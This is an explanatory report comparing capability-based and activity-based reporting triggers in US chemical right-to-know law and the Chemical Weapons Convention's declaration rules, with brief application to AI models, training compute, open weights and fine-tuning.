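# Capability and Activity Triggers in Chemical and AI Reporting Rules, and Exemptions for Capabilities That Need Modification

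## What does it mean for a reporting duty to attach to capability or to activity?

A reporting duty obliges the owner of a plant, a substance or a computer system to tell a public authority about it. Governments impose such duties on useful things that can be dangerous in some hands, largely so that they know where those things are before something goes wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has required reports on ordinary chemical plants since 1997. The European Union and some American states have more recently begun to require reports from companies that develop advanced AI models. Anyone drafting such a rule has to choose what triggers the duty, and the main choice is between what the plant or model could do (capability) and what its owner actually does with it (activity).

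A trigger is the fact that sets off a reporting duty. A threshold is the level at which the trigger takes effect, such as 10,000 pounds of a chemical. An exemption removes a case that would otherwise meet the trigger. The duty usually requires a declaration, a formal statement of facilities and activities that a state submits under a treaty or a company submits to its government. Verification means checking that declarations are correct and complete, using inspections, records, measurements or other information. Completeness is harder to check than correctness, because an undeclared plant has no paperwork for an inspector to compare it with. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security agreements and concluded that verification is essential to them. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because it has no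 formal inspection process and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work.

A trigger can attach to capability, meaning what a substance, plant or model could do, whether or not anyone does it. It can also attach to activity, such as producing a chemical or training a model. If it attaches to purpose, the same act counts when the actor means harm but not when the actor means to make fertiliser. A trigger can also attach to the owner, by name or by size, as when a law covers only firms above a certain revenue. Possession is hard to classify as either capability or activity. Someone who keeps a full tank of toxic gas is not doing anything with it, but the danger is more than hypothetical because the gas is already there.

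### Two reports on the same chemical

Two reporting duties in American chemical safety law show the difference. Section 312 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA) covers hazardous chemicals present on a site, while section 313 covers toxic chemicals that a site makes, processes or uses over a year. The section 313 reports feed a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Filing one report does not satisfy the other duty, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Reporting for TRI Facilities*.

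EPA's *EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting* (updated May 2026) gives the section 312 thresholds. A site must report if it holds 10,000 pounds or more of a hazardous chemical at any one time. For substances that EPA lists as extremely hazardous, the threshold is 500 pounds or the substance's planning quantity, whichever is lower. There is no list of ordinary hazardous chemicals. A chemical counts if it falls into one of the hazard classes in the federal workplace safety rules, for instance because it is flammable or causes cancer. Coverage therefore depends on what the substance can do, and EPA's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022) estimated that it includes about 800,000 chemicals, products and mixtures. Sites send their reports every March to state and local emergency planners and to the fire department.

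Section 313 bases the duty to report on how much of a listed chemical a site handles in a year. The list covers just over 800 chemicals and categories. Under EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a site must report a listed chemical if in the calendar year it made or imported more than 25,000 pounds, processed more than 25,000 pounds, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. Much lower thresholds, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins, apply to what EPA calls chemicals of special concern, including substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The site must also belong to a covered industry and have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees.

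The same instructions contain an example that shows the difference between the two duties. A refrigeration unit holds 15,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia at the start of the year, and the operator adds 2,000 pounds to top it up. Only the 2,000 pounds count as use, so the operator owes no section 313 report unless other uses of ammonia push the total over the threshold. But the site has held 15,000 pounds all along, which exceeds either of the main section 312 thresholds, so the operator owes a report under that section. If the operator had recharged the whole unit during the year, use would have been 15,000 pounds and both duties would have applied, even though the amount of ammonia that could leak would have been the same.

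A plant can also exceed the section 313 threshold while staying below the one in section 312. A paint factory might receive 3,000 pounds of a listed solvent each week and mix all of it into paint before the next delivery. If the solvent is not an extremely hazardous substance, section 312 does not apply to it, because the factory never has 10,000 pounds on hand. But the factory processes 156,000 pounds over the year, about six times the section 313 threshold.

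The two sections differ because they serve different purposes. EPA's *EPCRA 313 Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that the section 313 list focuses on chemicals with chronic effects on health and the environment, while the Act's other lists cover chemicals of concern for emergency planning. A fire crew needs to know what is in a building when it arrives, while someone who has lived downwind for twenty years has more use for the annual figures.

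Neither section relies on only one kind of trigger. Section 312 attaches to possession of substances that are capable of doing harm, but it exempts chemicals in a research laboratory under the direct supervision of a qualified person and chemicals used in routine farming. Both exemptions depend on what the owner uses the chemicals for. Section 313's ten-employee condition is a test of size, and EPA may also require reports from a particular site that doesn't meet the employee or industry criteria, after considering factors such as the chemical's toxicity, how close people live and the site's history of releases. Most working rules are similarly mixed, so calling one an activity trigger or a capability trigger describes the condition that decides most cases.

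### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention bans chemical weapons by reference to purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but it would be a weapon if someone held it for a gas attack. Because of the condition on types and quantities, the test doesn't depend on stated intent alone. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent, for example, would contradict a state's claim of medical use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty for its 193 member states, receiving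 their declarations and sending inspectors to check them.

Inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is for by looking at it, so the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention based most declaration duties on lists. Three schedules list the chemicals subject to verification, roughly in order of their relevance to chemical warfare and the extent of their commercial use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been "developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a chemical weapon", according to guidelines reprinted by the OPCW (2019), or that pose a high risk for other reasons, such as a closely related structure. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial use, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Plants that make none of these may still have to be declared. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, such weapons could re-emerge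 if existing chemical facilities were repurposed. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that face inspection, explains that plants making unscheduled organic chemicals matter because of their "versatile production capabilities". These plants are therefore covered because of what they could make, although the duty applies only once their actual production reaches a certain tonnage.

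### AI models

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the model over a vast body of text and other data, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For common designs, a rough estimate is six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers then add further rounds of training in which the model attempts tasks and the successful attempts are used to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model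 on another 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Laws on AI often use training compute as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what they are meant to regulate.

A model that has learned a lot of chemistry may be able to help a student or a poisoner. To prevent misuse, developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Some of these safeguards are built into the model's weights and others run on the developer's servers, so only the first kind stays with the weights when they are released. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a model that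 another party developed, can then fine-tune the model without asking, and the developer can neither see the result nor recall the file. "What the model can do" may therefore refer to what the public version can do, what the same weights can do without the surrounding filters, or what a competent engineer could modify them to do. Wasil and colleagues chose their five agreements because each deals with dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and hostile uses, and they consider AI to be dual-use as well.

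### Two errors and six tests

A trigger can catch harmless cases, which costs their owners money and overloads the authority with paperwork, or it can miss dangerous ones. Moving a trigger's threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. Lowering the section 313 threshold from 25,000 pounds to 2,500 would add some sites worth knowing about to the inventory, along with many that are not. To reduce both errors together, a drafter has to base the trigger on a different fact, one more closely tied to the danger.

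Which cases count as errors depends on what the rule is for. Section 313's failure to cover the ammonia unit matters to anyone worried about a sudden leak, but not to someone studying routine emissions from a tight system. Section 313 also produces the opposite error by design, because a site that crosses a threshold must file even if it released nothing all year. EPA reduces this burden by allowing a shorter form for a chemical if the site's releases and other waste of it total no more than 500 pounds, the site handled no more than a million pounds of it, and it is not a chemical of special concern.

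Counting errors is only part of judging a trigger, because someone also has to operate it. Six tests cover most of what matters.

Relevance is how closely the fact that triggers reporting tracks the danger. The weight of a chemical in a tank is a fairly good indicator of how large a leak could be, but a poor one of long-term exposure in the neighbourhood.

A trigger can be easy for an owner to measure but hard for an outsider to check. EPA suggests that owners work out whether section 313 applies to them from purchase records, inventory data and a process engineer's calculations, which most factories already have. A fire inspector can read the gauge on a tank in a few minutes, but a year's throughput exists only in records, and EPA does not require a site that stays under the section 313 thresholds to keep any records of its uses or releases. An outsider who doubts that such a site was under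 the threshold may find no records to check.

Reporting duties also differ in how early they give warning. Someone who processes 30,000 pounds of a listed chemical in January 2026 need not report it until 1 July 2027, about eighteen months later. EPCRA also has a faster duty. Under section 311, a site must notify emergency planners and the fire department within 30 days of a hazardous chemical first reaching the threshold. An eighteen-month delay does little damage in a rule about long-term pollution, but it could defeat the purpose of a rule about weapons.

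Burden covers the time and money that owners spend on reporting and that the authority spends on reading their reports. More than 23,000 facilities report to the Toxics Release Inventory, filing a separate form for each chemical. Firms that never have to report also bear some of the burden, because they must still do the calculations to find that out.

The last test is how hard the duty is to avoid. An owner may try to stay just below a threshold or divide one operation into several. EPCRA limits such avoidance by treating adjoining sites under common control as a single facility and by adding together the amounts of all chemicals in a category. But avoidance is still possible because each of the three activities in section 313 has its own threshold, and EPA does not add the amounts across activities. A site that processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical and otherwise uses 6,000 pounds of it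 owes no report, even though it has handled 26,000 pounds.

### Conversion time

The word "could" in a capability trigger leaves open how soon a plant must be able to make a chemical. Suppose two plants make the same harmless product in the same quantity, and neither can currently make a certain chemical of concern. Plant A is a multipurpose plant whose staff can switch its equipment between products, and they would need a week to set it up for the chemical. Plant B has equipment for a single product, and its owner would need a year to order and install new vessels and train people to run them.

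An activity trigger that counts production of the chemical of concern applies to neither plant, because neither has made any. A capability trigger also applies to neither if "could" means "could today". If the drafter writes "could within a month", only Plant A must report, but if the drafter writes "could within two years", both must. Conversion time is the time needed to turn a permitted plant or model into one with the capability of concern. Unless a capability trigger includes a figure for conversion time, explicit or understood, owners have to guess how far ahead to look. A modification exemption excludes a capability that needs further engineering work before someone can use it. Without a time limit, the exemption applies whether that work would take a week or a year.

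How much warning a government gets depends on how long a conversion takes and how often inspectors visit. Suppose that an inspector visits each plant once a year and would recognise a conversion under way. Plant B's conversion takes a year, so a visit will fall within it. At Plant A the work takes only seven days, and the chance of a visit during that time is about 2 per cent. The UK government reports that its sites handling Schedule 2 chemicals have been inspected every three to four years on average. With one visit every four years, the chance of catching even Plant B's conversion drops to one in four.

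Conversion time is also an estimate, and it depends on the people as much as on the plant. A team with spare parts and experience of the process will convert a plant faster than one that starts from a textbook, and a government in a hurry can shorten the work by paying for night shifts. For an AI model, the corresponding work is often fine-tuning, and the time it takes depends on the data, the computers and the skill of whoever holds the weights.

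## What must a chemical plant declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state must declare a civilian plant because of what the plant made or handled in recent years, or what its owner plans for the next year. Only a few of the industry rules depend on what a plant could make, and that capability alone does not require an ordinary plant to be declared. The rules therefore rarely require anyone to estimate how long it would take to convert a plant.

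The binding rules are in an annex to the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) posts the parts on Schedules 2 and 3 under the title *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site has the part on unlisted chemicals. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), revised in 2022, is not itself binding, but it explains the forms and collects member states' decisions on points the annex left open. Companies report to a national authority, which sends the state's declarations to the OPCW.

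### The thresholds

Under the Convention, production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing is a physical step, such as purifying or blending, that leaves the chemical unchanged, and consumption means converting it into another chemical. A firm that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide and blends it for sale is therefore processing, even if it calls itself a producer. A plant is a relatively self-contained building or area with its own production equipment. A plant site is one or more plants under the same operational control, together with their shared offices, laboratories and storage areas.

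| Category | What counts | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | Past year and coming year |
| Schedule 2A* (marked with an asterisk) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | Any of the past three years, or the next |
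| Schedule 2A (the rest of part A) | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Any of the past three years, or the next |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Any of the past three years, or the next |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Past year or next year |
| OCPF: any unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis, added up over the site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Past year |
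| OCPF: one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis in a plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Past year |

The treaty restricts who may make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve and blister agents. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, states may allow production only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility approved by the state. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each, but only one of them may do protective work. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site exempts laboratories that make less than 100 g a year from declaration and inspection, unless the work is protective. The exemption would cover a university laboratory that makes 50 g a year for drug research, but not a defence laboratory that makes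 the same amount to test gas masks.

For Schedule 2, each declaration threshold is a tenth of the inspection threshold. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) still lists the same figures for British firms. Only Schedule 2 has the three-year look-back. If a plant made 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in 2023 and then stopped, its state must keep declaring the plant through the declaration due in March 2026. The look-back makes an activity trigger work partly like a capability trigger, since a plant that made a chemical two years ago can probably still make it.

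The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each plant rather than to the whole site. If two plants at a site each consume 6 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in a year, both exceed the declaration threshold, but neither exceeds the 10-tonne threshold for routine inspection, even though the site consumes 12 tonnes in total. The OPCW asks states to point out such sites in the letter that accompanies the declaration.

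Only production of a Schedule 3 chemical has to be declared, so a factory may buy and consume 10,000 tonnes of one without declaring it. The inspection threshold applies to a site's total production of Schedule 3 chemicals, but the total includes only chemicals made in amounts above 30 tonnes, according to the text that FAS posts. A site that makes 70 tonnes each of three Schedule 3 chemicals has a total of 210 tonnes and is open to inspection, while one that makes 25 tonnes each of ten has nothing to declare, even though it produces 250 tonnes altogether.

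Possessing a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical does not trigger a plant-site declaration, though possession does trigger the American duty under section 312. A trader could store 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical all year without having to declare the site. The trader's imports and exports are still included in the national totals that each state reports for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, broken down by partner country. But the importing and exporting states often report different amounts for the same trade, and the OPCW describes these mismatches as a major issue in its handbook.

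A plant may also have to declare a listed chemical that it never stores. In many processes, such a chemical forms in one vessel and is used up in the next without ever leaving the equipment. Member states agreed in 2004 that this counts as production if the chemical is stable enough to isolate. The amount may have to come from a theoretical calculation, because the operator never measures it.

### Where capability enters

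Capability matters most in deciding which chemicals go on the lists. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, the copy of the guidelines kept by India's national authority for the treaty, allows Schedule 1 to include chemicals that nobody has ever used as a weapon. Similarly, a chemical may go on Schedule 2 because it could serve as a precursor in the last step of making a more dangerous one, or on Schedule 3 because its toxicity and other properties "might enable it to be used as a chemical weapon". States have been slow to change the lists, and first amended them in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

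The treaty measures a plant's capability by its production capacity, which Article II defines as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical". The figure must be based on the process the facility actually uses or, if that process is not yet running, the one it plans to use. The owner uses the nameplate capacity, which is the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions set for maximum quantity. If there is no nameplate figure, the owner uses the design capacity, which is the corresponding theoretical output, calculated rather than tested.

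A multipurpose plant may make a given chemical for only part of the year, so the OPCW's handbook also assumes that the plant makes only that chemical for a full year. For example, a plant might make 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in a six-week campaign, or 2 tonnes a week. If that was its maximum rate and it never had to stop for maintenance, its capacity for the chemical would be 104 tonnes a year. If the plant also makes a second Schedule 2 chemical on another line, the capacity figure for that chemical rests on the same assumption, so adding the two figures could overstate the plant's total capacity.

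The Convention defines production capacity narrowly, as how much of a specific chemical a plant could make with a process it uses or plans to use. Under this definition, a multipurpose plant has no production capacity for a chemical that nobody makes or plans to make there, even if the staff could set up the equipment within a week. The definition does not take conversion time into account.

States report production capacity only for Schedule 2 plants, and only for the Schedule 2 chemicals that already require the plant to be declared. A plant that only processes or consumes such a chemical has no production capacity to report. States need not report capacity for Schedule 3 plants, as Tanzman and Kellman (2000) note in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The annex also does not require capacity in the list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

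Consider two plants that can make the same Schedule 2B chemical. The first has a nameplate capacity of 500 tonnes a year, but it did not make, process or consume any from 2023 to 2025, and its owner plans none for 2026. The second can make only 5 tonnes a year, but made 1.2 tonnes in 2025, slightly over the threshold.

The state doesn't have to declare the first plant. For the second, it must declare the owner, the address, the plant's main activities, the amount made, the purpose and the capacity. The OPCW therefore learns of the second plant's 5 tonnes of capacity but not of the first plant's 500. It has no right to routinely inspect either plant for this chemical, because even the second plant's 1.2 tonnes is well below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

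If the chemical were on Schedule 3 instead, the state would have to declare the second plant only if it made more than 30 tonnes. If it made 31, the state would report its output as a range, "30 to 200 tonnes", but not its capacity. The idle plant's site would still be declared as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, but that entry would not include the listed chemical or the 500 tonnes.

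Capability matters more once inspectors are on site. On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold, the FAS text requires them to assess the site's risk, considering its production capacity and its "capability and convertibility" for starting to make, store or fill toxic chemicals. Convertibility is the closest thing to conversion time in the rules for ordinary industry, and the assessment affects how often inspectors return and how thorough they are. But they make this assessment only at sites already subject to inspection because of past or planned activity. Former weapons factories fall under separate and much stricter rules.

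### When declarations are due

A state must declare its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants twice a year. It declares past activities within 90 days of the end of the year (by the end of March) and anticipated activities at least 60 days before the next year begins (around the start of November). For a Schedule 2 plant, the forecast must include the periods of production, processing or consumption, preferably accurate to within three months.

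If the owner's plans change after the forecast, the state must declare the additional activity at least five days before it begins. For a declared Schedule 2 plant, additional activity includes any increase in the forecast amount, work on a new listed chemical, or a run outside the declared period. For a Schedule 3 plant, a new chemical or a new purpose also counts, but an increase counts only if it moves the plant into a higher production range.

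The five-day rule also applies to undeclared plants, so it covers the idle 500-tonne plant. At full rate, that plant would make about 1.4 tonnes a day and pass the Schedule 2B threshold within its first day. The OPCW gets five days' notice of the restart if the plant's state follows the rule. If the state overlooks the rule and the plant restarts in January 2026, the OPCW may not find out until the declaration due in March 2027, nearly fifteen months later.

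According to the OPCW, states make many declarations of additional activities late, and many of these activities come to light only in the next declaration on past activities or during an inspection. Most of these delays may be administrative, but they make a real violation harder to notice. Tanzman and Kellman likewise warned that if many states' trade declarations are late or inaccurate, evidence of a serious breach could be "lost in the noise".

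The OPCW gets much more notice of Schedule 1 work. A state must declare a new facility 180 days before it starts operating and give the same notice of changes to an existing one. The state sends its forecast 90 days before the year begins and its report on past activities within 90 days of the year's end. The United States asks its firms for 200 days' notice of a new facility, according to a Schedule 1 handbook on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

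The Convention does not require states to forecast production at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Each state updates its list of these facilities by the end of March each year, based on the previous year's production. A factory that passes 200 tonnes in February 2026 therefore need not appear on the list until March 2027.

Declarations may also fail to show that a plant has stopped production. If a state stops declaring a Schedule 2 or 3 site, the OPCW cannot tell whether the site has fallen below the threshold or the state has forgotten it. An OCPF stays on the list until the state updates its entry or asks for its removal, so the OPCW used to send inspectors to sites that no longer qualified. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that states replace their whole list every year. States now renew about 99 per cent of entries each year, and fewer inspections are wasted.

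### Chemicals on no list

The treaty covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) because equipment that makes a dye or a drug may be able to make other chemicals. But whether a state has to declare an OCPF depends on how many tonnes the plant made, although negotiators had considered basing declarations on what plants could make.

Tonnage is a practical but loose proxy for versatility, which is a matter of engineering judgement, because a company already knows its tonnage. A huge factory that can make only one product must be declared, while a small multipurpose plant that makes 150 tonnes a year may not have to be. The lower threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine helps somewhat. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already works with these elements is closer to being able to make such weapons.

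The declaration adds little information to make up for the weakness of the proxy. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state gives each site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a production range, the lowest being "under 1,000 tonnes" and the highest "above 10,000 tonnes". The state does not have to report whether the equipment is dedicated to one product or multipurpose, although the annex requires this for every declared Schedule 2 plant.

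The tonnage also depends on how the site divides its work among plants, even when the chemistry and the output are the same. If a single plant makes 150 tonnes of an intermediate and turns all of it into 150 tonnes of a final product, only the final product counts, and the site stays below the 200-tonne threshold. If one plant makes the intermediate and a second plant on the same site turns it into the product, both amounts count, so the total is 300 tonnes and the state must declare the site.

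A site that makes only hydrocarbons, which contain only carbon and hydrogen, or only explosives is exempt, whatever its size. If it also synthesises any other discrete organic chemical, the exemption ends and the hydrocarbons or explosives count towards its total. A petrochemical site that produces 300,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons and 5 tonnes of an alcohol is therefore declarable, in the highest production range.

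The definition of a discrete organic chemical excludes polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up most plastics, and oligomers, which are short chains. Member states have not agreed how short a chain can be and still count as an oligomer, but the OPCW recommends a minimum of three repeating units as a general rule. The monomers that link to form these chains are discrete organic chemicals. A factory must therefore declare making more than 200 tonnes of vinyl chloride, but not turning purchased vinyl chloride into PVC.

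Owners and officials often get these rules wrong. Some declare sulphuric acid because it contains sulphur, although it contains no carbon and so is not an organic chemical. Others declare sites that only blend chemicals they have bought. The OPCW attributes a large share of its unnecessary OCPF inspections to such mistakes, which it usually discovers only when inspectors arrive.

### Dilute mixtures

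For Schedules 2 and 3, the annex generally exempts mixtures that contain a low concentration of a listed chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it from the mixture pose a risk to the treaty's aims. Member states later converted this test into percentages. A mixture with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical is exempt. For the two tiers of Schedule 2A the limit is 1 per cent, but a mixture with between 1 and 10 per cent is also exempt if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. The unlisted chemicals that OCPFs make have no concentration exemption.

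The rule that exempts mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B chemical is a modification exemption, because the chemical already exists but someone would have to separate it from the mixture before using it. The percentage is a proxy for how hard that is. It is easy to check but creates an abrupt cut-off. A plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture has handled 300 tonnes of the chemical and need not appear in a declaration. If another plant processes 4 tonnes of a 31 per cent mixture, it has handled 1.24 tonnes and the state must declare it. The annex mentions total weight as well as ease of recovery, but the 30 per cent rule has no weight limit. The rule for Schedule 2A does depend on weight, but only for mixtures above 1 per cent.

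## Why did treaty negotiators consider declaring plants for what they could make?

A rule based only on listed chemicals would miss a factory that makes dyes one month and could make a nerve agent the next. Between 1985 and 1992, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried several ways to make such factories declarable. They never agreed on what made a plant "capable", so they settled for a rule based on how many tonnes it produced.

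The negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 40 member states decided by consensus, so any one government could hold up a clause. The conference's committee on chemical weapons kept a "rolling text", a draft treaty with the disputed words in square brackets. Most delegations belonged to one of three blocs: the Western states, the Socialist Group around the Soviet Union, and the Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned and developing countries.

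By 1989 the draft treaty had three schedules of chemicals, and a state would have to report a plant once its work with a listed chemical passed a threshold. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, described the gaps that some delegations saw in this system. Inspectors would not routinely visit plants that handled only Schedule 3 chemicals, some other declared plants, or any plant that declared nothing. Nor would anyone monitor an undeclared unit next to a declared one at the same site. Bernauer thought this last gap mattered most at modern multipurpose plants, which could switch quickly from peaceful products to prohibited ones.

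The draft did provide for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a site in another. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote that negotiators originally saw them as "rather dramatic measures of last resort" (Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*). A government would hesitate to demand one merely because a foreign factory had versatile equipment. Some countries also feared that others would use challenges for political ends.

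Some delegations argued that there were no gaps because the planned system already covered every facility. They preferred to make challenge inspections more ordinary rather than invent a substitute. The United States at first argued that nobody could know how large the remaining gap was until states had agreed the rules for challenge inspections, but it soon changed its mind and supported additional procedures.

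### The fourth list

The earliest proposal judged a plant's capability by its products. In 1985 negotiators began to discuss a fourth list, for chemicals that were in the most poisonous class but that no state was using as weapons. One reason was that new technology might later turn some of these chemicals into weapons. The other was that a factory making an extremely poisonous substance for a legitimate purpose already has some of the equipment a weapons factory needs, such as safety systems. The Netherlands argued that the owner could easily switch such a plant to Schedule 1 chemicals, and that without the fourth list the plant might never appear in a declaration.

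The fourth list would have been an activity trigger, because the duty to declare depended on making or using a listed poison. But that activity was a proxy for a plant's ability to make something else.

The fourth list entered the rolling text in 1987, and by the end of that year chemical industry associations in both the United States and Europe opposed it. Drug companies and research laboratories handled many of these substances in small amounts. The proposed inspections were almost the same as those for Schedule 2, and the companies feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets. It was also hard to decide what belonged on the list. Perhaps thousands of compounds qualified, and nobody had precisely measured the toxicity of many of them. Some arose only as by-products, occasionally in large quantities.

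Italy objected that toxicity was only weakly related to use as a weapon, since an agent also had to be cheap and practical to manufacture in quantity. Any well-equipped laboratory might make 10 kg of a chemical on the list, so the duty to declare could burden research without revealing weapons programmes. This is a good argument against using the list to predict future weapons. It is weaker against the Dutch argument about equipment, because a plant built to handle a poison with no military use can also handle a militarily useful one.

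The Socialist Group supported the fourth list longest, but in 1989 the committee deleted it and created a new part of Schedule 2 for the same class of chemicals. A footnote in a committee report reprinted by the Conference on Disarmament (1990) records the change. At the end of 1989 the new part contained only amiton, which the finished treaty puts in Schedule 2A. Delegations had also suggested two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but had not agreed on them. Bernauer judged that relabelling the list had not solved the problem, because a list of one chemical could identify very few capable plants.

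East Germany then suggested an open list to which any state could add a chemical that worried it. States would report plants that made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and those plants would face short random checks instead of full inspections. This addressed the complaint that nobody could write a complete list, because the list no longer had to be complete when the treaty began. The proposal would still have missed a versatile plant that handled none of the listed chemicals.

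### Measuring what a plant could produce

Negotiators also tried to measure capacity directly, because a plant might make none of a listed chemical, or stay below the threshold, and still be able to make far more. One option was to declare every plant that had ever made chemicals for weapons, but that would leave out plants with no such history. The alternative was to declare any plant whose production capacity exceeded a set figure, which required the treaty to define capacity.

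An American working paper, WP.171, became the basis for consultations in 1987 among experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, the Netherlands and both German states. According to Bernauer, the worry behind the work was that if a plant's capacity for an important precursor clearly exceeded any legitimate commercial need, other states would suspect that the owner meant to use the excess for weapons. A plant able to make 500 tonnes a year with customers for only 50, for example, would raise this suspicion.

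The experts' method, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989), scaled up from what the plant was already doing:

capacity per year = (quantity produced ÷ hours of production) × hours available per year × number of units

Suppose a plant's only production unit makes 12 tonnes of a chemical in 1,000 hours and is available for 7,500 hours a year. The plant's capacity is then 90 tonnes a year. For a plant not yet operating, the experts used nameplate or design capacity instead of actual output, and planned hours instead of actual hours.

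The experts recognised that the formula can exaggerate capacity when production is small. If the same unit made only 0.2 tonnes in a 40-hour trial, the formula would give it a capacity of 37.5 tonnes, although the staff might be unable to repeat the trial all year. For chemicals on the fourth list, which was still in the draft at the time, the experts suggested using the formula only where annual production exceeded five tonnes. They also had not fixed the number of available hours, which they expected to differ between continuous plants, batch plants dedicated to one product and multipurpose batch plants. A later version replaced this number with an operational factor that inspectors might work out on their first visit.

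Checking what a plant could make was also difficult, because it could require technical information about the process that companies wanted to protect. The experts discussed using production logbooks and how much of this information inspectors would need to see.

The wording of the definition turned out to matter more than the calculation. One version covered only a substance the facility was actually producing. The version the experts preferred, which the treaty later adopted, also covered planned processes. The consultations had produced a way to estimate how much more of a known product a plant could make, but no way to determine what else it could make.

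Other parts of the draft had to wait until states agreed what "capacity" meant. For example, the draft excluded small plants from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, with the limit in brackets at 1,000 to 2,000 kg a year. A footnote postponed the choice of figure until "capacity" was defined.

For the single small facility where a state could make Schedule 1 chemicals, negotiators avoided the problem by planning to cap the volume of the reaction vessels, with proposals of 1, 10 and 100 litres. An inspector can check a vessel's volume without asking what the owner intends to make in it. Bernauer thought that precise features like this might replace the disputed term elsewhere. But the small facility is a single site built for a known purpose, where limiting size directly limits the danger. In ordinary industry, large vessels are common and most hold nothing of interest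 to inspectors.

### National registers and random checks

West Germany proposed checking capable plants without first having to show that any of them was suspicious. It made the case in a two-page working paper in January 1988, *Verification of non-production* (Federal Republic of Germany, 1988), and added the details later that year. Each state would draw up a national register of chemical plants with a production capacity above a threshold. The treaty organisation's staff would then pick plants from the registers at random and visit them at short notice for "ad hoc checks".

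A check would last a few hours. Inspectors would take samples and analyse them on the spot with mobile instruments, looking only for listed chemicals that the state had failed to declare. They would investigate further only if they found one. The organisation would need one general agreement with each state rather than one for every plant, and its staff could not start a check on the basis of a tip from another government. This restriction kept the checks free of accusation, but it also meant that inspectors could not use the best information available about where to go.

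The register was fully a capability trigger, since a plant would enter it because of what it could make, whatever it was making. The check was about activity, because it could establish that no undeclared listed chemical was present that day, but the owner of a multipurpose plant could still switch production a month later. Any deterrent would have to come from the chance of another visit.

West Germany tested the inspection format at home in June 1989 and presented the results that August in its *Report on a trial inspection* (1989). According to Bernauer, the test was said to show that inspectors could establish within a few hours, with a high degree of certainty, that no prohibited activity had taken place. West Germany was testing its own proposal, and a single trial cannot show how often such checks would miss a violation, but the result was evidence against the fear that short inspections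 were impractical. West German companies were also more used to foreign inspectors than most, because the Western European Union, a defence alliance, had carried out similar inspections in their industry since 1956.

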